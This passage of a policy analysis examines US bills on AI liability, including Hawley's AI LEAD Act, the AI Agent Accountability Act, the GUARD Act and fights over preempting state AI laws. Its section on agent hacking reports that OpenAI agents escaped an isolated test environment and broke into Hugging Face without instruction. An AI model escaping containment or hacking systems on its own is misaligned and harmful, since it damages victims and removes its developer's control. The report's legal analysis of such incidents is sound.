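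The claim against the large developer depends more on how it distributed the model. If it advertised the model for companion apps, it authorised this use and would have to defend the model's safeguards. If it banned such apps and had no reason to expect one, the small company's changes might count as a substantial modification. Even then, the large developer would escape strict liability only if those changes were the sole cause of the harm. That defence would be weaker if the model encouraged self-harm without any special instructions.

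Who pays would matter a great deal to the boy's family, since a company with 12 employees may have little money. The Act makes a developer and deployer that are both at fault "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally lets a claimant collect the whole sum from either defendant, but liability for a portion does not. If the small company caused 70% of the harm and went bankrupt, the wording does not make clear whether the large developer would owe the family 30% of the damages or all of them.

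The boy could sue until he turned 22. His parents' own claims would get no extension, so they would have to sue within four years of learning what had happened and why. In every version of the case, even under strict liability, the family's lawyers would still have to prove that the app caused the injury, which is often the hardest part when a teenager was already unwell.

### Hacking by AI agents

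AI agents that break into computers raise a different problem, because the victim is usually not a customer. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who enter computers without authorisation. Johnson (2026) explained in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. When an agent breaks in on its own initiative, there may be no person who knew those facts.

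Paul Ohm, the law professor at the September 2026 hearing, illustrated the gap by saying that the reports on OpenAI's agents would read like an indictment that included a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" throughout. But no employee told the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to a CFAA charge "as the statute exists today". Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, disagreed, arguing that after several such hacks companies can no longer claim not to know what their agents might do. Those earlier hacks are good evidence that a company took a known risk, but weaker evidence that anyone intended a particular break-in.

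Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA to reach companies in that position. The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, described separate rules for the two groups, each with criminal and civil liability:

- An operator is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer is liable if it did not adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking, and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of it.

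Roll Call described Hawley's plan as liability for "reckless design" by AI companies and "reckless deployment" by users. A reckless person is aware of a serious risk and ignores it, while the "should have known" standard for companies also covers a person who never noticed the risk. Civil courts routinely use "should have known", but it is a severe test for a crime that carries a prison sentence. For operators, recklessness covers more than the knowledge standard does, because someone who launches an agent despite an obvious danger is reckless but may not know that it will do damage.

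Murphy's office said the bill would make developers prioritise safety "or Face Prison Time", in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Under the CFAA, a first offence of recklessly damaging a computer after an intentional break-in already carries up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the damage was intentional. Companies cannot go to prison, so prosecutors would have to show what individual executives knew or should have known. The bill would also give state attorneys general a role in enforcement alongside the US Attorney General.

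The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already allows some victims to sue, but it expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software. Congress would need to change that provision or add an exception before a victim could sue a developer under it for leaving out reasonable safeguards.

According to LaCasse, Ohm suggested a private right of action under the CFAA against developers and deployers whose agents commit cyberattacks. He also recommended strict liability when such an attack causes death or serious physical injury, so the victim would not have to prove what anyone knew or intended. In the House, Lori Trahan went further with her draft CLAIM Act. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that it would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

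### A break-in during internal testing

OpenAI had not released the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Hawley regards agents as products, but the AI LEAD Act is poorly suited to this case.

A strict liability claim would probably fail, because the Act requires a defect "at the time of sale or distribution" and OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed its agents. The alternative-design requirement refers to the same moment. The best remaining claim would be that OpenAI was careless in design, which the Act defines to include testing. A claimant could argue that OpenAI tested its agents without reasonable care, or that the testing arrangement was manifestly unreasonable. A court might accept this, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that Congress wrote the law for products on the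 market.

Hugging Face might not be able to sue at all. The Act defines a "person" to include corporations, but allows only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals to sue. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the title of the section on developers refers to harm to a "business or consumer". The sponsors could fix both problems by adding internal use to the defect rules and companies to the list of who may sue.

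The AI Agent Accountability Act would cover this case better because neither of its rules depends on a sale. OpenAI was both developer and operator. It was testing the agents' hacking skills, so it could hardly deny knowing they could hack. A trial would therefore focus on whether its safeguards were reasonable. The operator rule would be harder to apply to a first incident, because OpenAI could say it had expected the isolation to hold. Whatever the final wording, prosecutors could not use the bill against OpenAI for the July attack, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

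### Bills on personal data and on chatbots for minors

Hawley also wants to make companies liable for how they gather training data. In July 2025, he and Blumenthal introduced the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*, which would let people sue companies that collect, use or sell their data without express prior consent. It would also bar AI companies from training on copyrighted works without permission. Developers have argued in court that such training is often lawful fair use, a defence the bill would make far less valuable. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and in June 2026 the bill tracker wtfvote.us showed no further action.

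The GUARD Act relies more on bans and criminal penalties than on private lawsuits. Hawley introduced it in October 2025 with parents whose children had died or harmed themselves. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human or licensed professionals. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves or commit violence, according to Hawley's office. The original bill also required companies to verify users' ages, Roll Call reported, which would mean collecting more information about adults too. The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved an amended version, and U.S. Congress' *S. 3062* (2025) shows it on the Senate calendar, eligible for a floor vote. Its cosponsors range from Mike Lee and Tom Cotton on the right to Peter Welch and Sheldon Whitehouse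 on the left.

The GUARD Act could also strengthen lawsuits under the AI LEAD Act, which treats a system as defective if it breaks an applicable product safety law. The 15-year-old's lawyers, for example, could point to the ban on companions for minors instead of arguing over alternative designs. That would require Congress to pass both bills. The AI LEAD Act went to the Judiciary Committee in September 2025. If it lapses with this Congress, a new version would need another Democrat to lead it, because Durbin is retiring from the Senate.

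### Objections and replies

The AI LEAD Act defines an AI system as almost any software that helps to make predictions, recommendations or decisions by "algorithmic or computational methods", which would include a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. A harmless spreadsheet would create no liability, but the Act covers financial loss, so a faulty formula could lead to a federal product liability case unrelated to the dangers its sponsors describe. The sponsors could narrow the definition and give up little of what they want.

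Reason criticized both this Act and the Risk Evaluation Act for the cost of safety work. The bill is meant to make companies spend more on safety, but the burden would fall unevenly. The Act has no exemption for small firms, and even a blameless deployer must hire a lawyer to get out of a case. Volunteers are even more exposed. Strict liability traditionally applies to businesses that sell products, but the Act defines a developer as anyone who designs or codes a system for personal use or for others, so a student who published a free model could be strictly liable for its defects.

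The Act's clause covering past harm seems unfair to companies that followed the law as it stood. The Constitution's ban on retroactive laws covers criminal punishment, but courts usually allow Congress to change civil liability for past conduct if it does so clearly, as the Act does, and for a rational purpose. Without this clause, the families whose testimony Hawley relies on would get nothing from the Act. But future verdicts cannot make past products safer, so the clause has to be justified by compensation alone, not by the argument that liability encourages care.

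Free speech is a harder objection, because chatbots produce words. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable for a mushroom guide that led two readers to eat poisonous mushrooms, reasoning that product liability law does not cover ideas. The leading chatbot case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, a Character.AI user. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go ahead and declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

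Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on it. Conway's distinction suggests that claims over a missing age check are safer than claims over what a chatbot told a user. The AI LEAD Act includes a finding that it does not implicate "expressive speech", but that finding would not bind a court deciding the constitutional question. The Act also counts some "distortion of a person's behavior" as harm. A challenge would be strongest against this provision, because the phrase could describe the effect of a persuasive argument. The Act does not mention Section 230, so companies could still try the defence that the 2023 bill would have removed.

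*Garcia* also lends some support to the view that existing law is enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that creators are "liable for what they build and generate", and he and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law works better than new rules, according to Stanciuc. Bessent's first point is consistent with Hawley's own position. Ohm also praised the common law, the rules judges develop case by case, for its adaptability, and told the senators that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair practices could already support civil cases.

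The case for new legislation is strongest for autonomous agents. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". That may be too pessimistic about civil suits, since a victim can already sue a developer for negligence. But the victim would have to find out what went wrong inside the company, and Ohm pointed out that no law requires AI companies to report when attackers hack or misuse their most advanced models. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and repair the damage. Victims will need that information too if existing liability law is to work as Bessent expects.

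## Hawley's opposition to a federal ban on state AI laws

Many of the lawsuits people can already bring over AI depend on state law, as do most of the rules written specifically for AI. Dozens of states had passed AI laws by the end of 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025). Some banned sexual images made with AI without the subject's consent, while others protected whistleblowers or made businesses disclose their use of AI. Congress can override, or preempt, such laws, and Republican leaders have repeatedly tried to get it to do so since May 2025. Hawley openly fought the first two attempts, but his view of the later ones is harder to establish.

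### The ten-year ban in the House budget bill

House Republicans put the first ban into the budget bill that carried Trump's tax cuts. It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. Fortune (2025) noted that the wording could cover rules on anything from ChatGPT to software that helps decide who gets a job or a home. The ban would not have replaced the state laws with federal rules.

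The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May 2025. By then, the bill's sponsors had changed the ban to exempt state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Hawley objected at once, telling NOTUS, "I'll try to do everything I can to kill that" (*Hawley Says He'll 'Do Everything I Can to Kill' the AI Provision*). He asked why a party that believed in individual rights would stop states from protecting people's personal information, or artists' songs and writing. He also appealed to federalism, telling Business Insider that states should be able to "try out different regimes" (quoted in Tech Oversight Project, 2025). Two months later he introduced his federal bill on personal data and copyright, both subjects he had raised with NOTUS.

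### The broadband version and the 99 to 1 vote

Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of 60 votes, but the Byrd rule bars them from including provisions that have no direct effect on the budget. A plain ban on state AI laws would have had trouble meeting that test, so Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money. A state could draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if it gave up regulating AI for ten years.

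The condition was nominally milder than the House ban, because a state could keep its laws by refusing the money. The amount a state would lose by refusing was in dispute. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that a loophole put at risk the entire $42 billion federal programme for extending broadband to places that lack it. Few states with large rural areas could have refused that money. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the condition would probably also affect Texas, whose Republican governor had just signed a broad AI law.

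Hawley's office confirmed in early June that he was drafting an amendment with Democrats to delete the provision and would force a vote if it reached the Senate floor, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). He called the measure "extremely broadly written" in an interview for Whitford and Hughes's *US senators criticize state AI law moratorium as negotiations continue* (2025). On 24 June he promised on former Trump aide Steve Bannon's podcast to get the provision removed. Two people familiar with a letter against the provision that Marsha Blackburn sent to Majority Leader John Thune on 25 June told The Texas Tribune that Hawley had also signed it.

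By 26 June Hawley was less definite about his amendment. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, had reopened her review of Cruz's text, and he said he would wait for her decision. He conceded that a narrower provision might be more palatable. "But why are we doing this at all? I want to regulate," he added, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025).

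Blackburn then negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the period to five years and exempted certain state laws, including some on children's online safety. But the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so companies could still have challenged those laws. Cantwell said the deal gave AI and social media companies "a brand-new shield against litigation and state regulation", IAPP reported.

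Blackburn abandoned the compromise and joined Cantwell, the Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The amendment passed 99 to 1 in the early hours of 1 July 2025. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it, according to Inside Privacy, so Hawley voted in favour. Hawley had planned his own amendment to remove the provision.

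The vote margin is a poor measure of how senators felt about preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision after the deal collapsed, and he had already told NOTUS that he would pursue the idea in another bill if this attempt failed.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again within five months. In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he was considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The next day, Trump publicly called for one federal standard. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz promised to block what he called "a poison pill", according to Lima-Strong's *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (2025).

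Scalise gave up on adding the ban to the defence bill on 2 December, though he said that leaders were "still looking at other places". Quartz reported that Hawley posted on X, "Good. This is a terrible provision and should remain OUT."

He gave his fullest defence of state laws in a broadcast interview the following evening, which The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025) quoted at length. He said that states were leading the fight against deepfake pornography, online tracking of children and child traffickers, and that most of the states doing so were Republican. He conceded that some states probably had a "crazy regulation" or two, but accepted that as a consequence of letting them experiment. He blamed the push for preemption on lobbying by technology companies and predicted that they would try again.

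Hawley said the provision would leave no state regulation that "touches AI" in force. Nobody could check this because Republican leaders had not settled on a public text, but it would have overstated the House ban. That version exempted laws with criminal penalties, so states could have kept prosecuting people under many of their deepfake laws, but they would have lost the civil rules that make companies design their products differently. Hawley's point about Republican states is fairer for child safety than for AI in general, since California and Colorado had been among the most active in trying to regulate developers.

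Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over these laws, and told the Commerce Secretary to study whether he could withhold broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. It also asked for draft legislation to override conflicting state laws.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that the federal government's power over interstate commerce gave it enough authority. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge disagreed, citing a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld California's rules on pork even though they affected farmers in other states. Six months after the order, states had increased their regulation of AI, according to ABC News'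 *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Hawley had said nothing about the order by the following afternoon. Beecher Local's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails* (2025) found that none of the Republicans who had led the fight against the moratorium had condemned the order. Hawley does not appear to have commented on it since. Reluctance to criticise the president does not fully explain his silence, because he had publicly opposed the defence bill provision after Trump asked for it.

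The order may also have been harder for him to attack because its draft legislation would spare state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). These exemptions addressed his most popular argument but did not cover state laws on privacy or artists' work, which he had defended in May.

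### Preemption with federal rules attached

The 2026 proposals offered federal regulation in exchange for overriding state laws. In March, the White House sent Congress a four-page framework. Hawley said it contained "a lot to work with", particularly on children's safety online, according to Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026). His remark did not endorse preemption, and the framework did not settle the Republican dispute over state laws. Two months earlier, Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) still described him as an opponent of blocking state rules.

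In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page House draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Because the suspension covered only development, a state might have lost its rules on how companies train and test models but kept those on how employers use them. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions opposed it. An AI safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Hawley is not known to have commented on it.

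The Senate draft of September 2026 came closer to what Hawley wants from federal law because it included a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. Stan reported that Cruz was one of its negotiators and that developers could challenge a block in federal court. Hawley does not seem to have commented publicly on the part that would override state laws.

The bargain may return in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected differing state laws to survive the midterms but thought the election result could lead to a federal standard.

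### The arguments over preemption

Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules are a poor way to regulate products sold nationwide. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," said Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, in May 2025. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a "hodgepodge" of state rules would slow AI development and give America's adversaries an advantage.

The cost is a real problem for small companies because, unlike a large developer, a start-up with ten employees cannot employ lawyers to follow every state legislature. The newsletter AI Frontiers acknowledged this in an article against the 2025 moratorium, but found no clear case in which a company could not obey two states' AI laws at once. States have passed more laws since then, so that finding may not last. The argument about China is weaker, because its supporters rarely identify a state law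 that has held back an American model.

Hawley also has not really answered an objection to state AI laws on democratic grounds. Developers often build one product for the whole country that satisfies the strictest large state, so a California law can determine what people in Missouri are able to buy, even though they have no vote in California. Letting each state experiment works less well when one state's law affects the whole country.

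Hawley's best reply is that Congress has not passed anything to replace the state laws. Preemption usually replaces a state rule with a federal one, but the 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them. AI companies would still have had to obey criminal law and general laws on fraud or negligence, but hardly any rules written for AI. Congress would also have had less reason to act, because the industry would already have had the relief it wanted.

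That reply is much weaker against a federal law with strict duties, such as the September draft. It would then matter whether Hawley objects to preemption itself or only to preemption without regulation. The best evidence on this is a bill he sponsored.

### Section 304 of the AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, Hawley's product liability bill with Dick Durbin, would override state law "only where State law conflicts with the provisions of this Act" (U.S. Congress, section 304). States could adopt or enforce stronger protections as long as these "align with the principles of harm prevention, accountability, and transparency", so federal law would set a minimum. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) cites the Clean Air Act as an existing example of this approach.

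Suppose Missouri passes a law that makes the seller of a companion chatbot pay whenever the chatbot persuades a child to self-harm, even if no safer design was available. That law would stay in force because it would protect families more strongly than the AI LEAD Act, which normally requires them to prove that a safer design was available when they claim careless design. If Missouri instead barred lawsuits against any company whose chatbot had passed a state audit, the federal right to sue would override that bar.

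The House moratorium, by contrast, would have barred Missouri from enforcing its chatbot law for ten years and would have given the family no new federal claim in its place. Under Cruz's version, the state could have kept the law by giving up the federal money.

Section 304 would still cause arguments in court. A state might double the damages families can collect but halve the time they have to sue, and the Act gives judges no method for deciding whether such a law is stronger overall. The section also wouldn't do much for a start-up that sells in every state. Although the Act's findings say that a federal framework "will remove barriers to interstate commerce", companies would have to follow both the federal minimum and every stricter state law.

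Hawley does not reject all preemption. He has sponsored a bill that overrides state laws that conflict with federal protections, and in June 2025 he was at least willing to consider a narrower moratorium. He does not seem to have said whether he would accept strict federal rules if they barred states from going further. His remark that he wants to regulate suggests he might negotiate on this, but section 304 suggests he would start by asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

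### The pause on data centres

Hawley does support a pause on the construction of data centres, which he called for in November 2026, Newsweek reported. This is consistent with his opposition to the moratorium on state AI laws, because that moratorium would have restricted the governments that regulate companies rather than the companies themselves.

He had been moving in this direction since at least March, when Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt new data centres nationwide. Hawley said then that the bill "gets at" local concerns about electricity bills and water use, and warned that voters would punish lawmakers who let technology companies ignore them.
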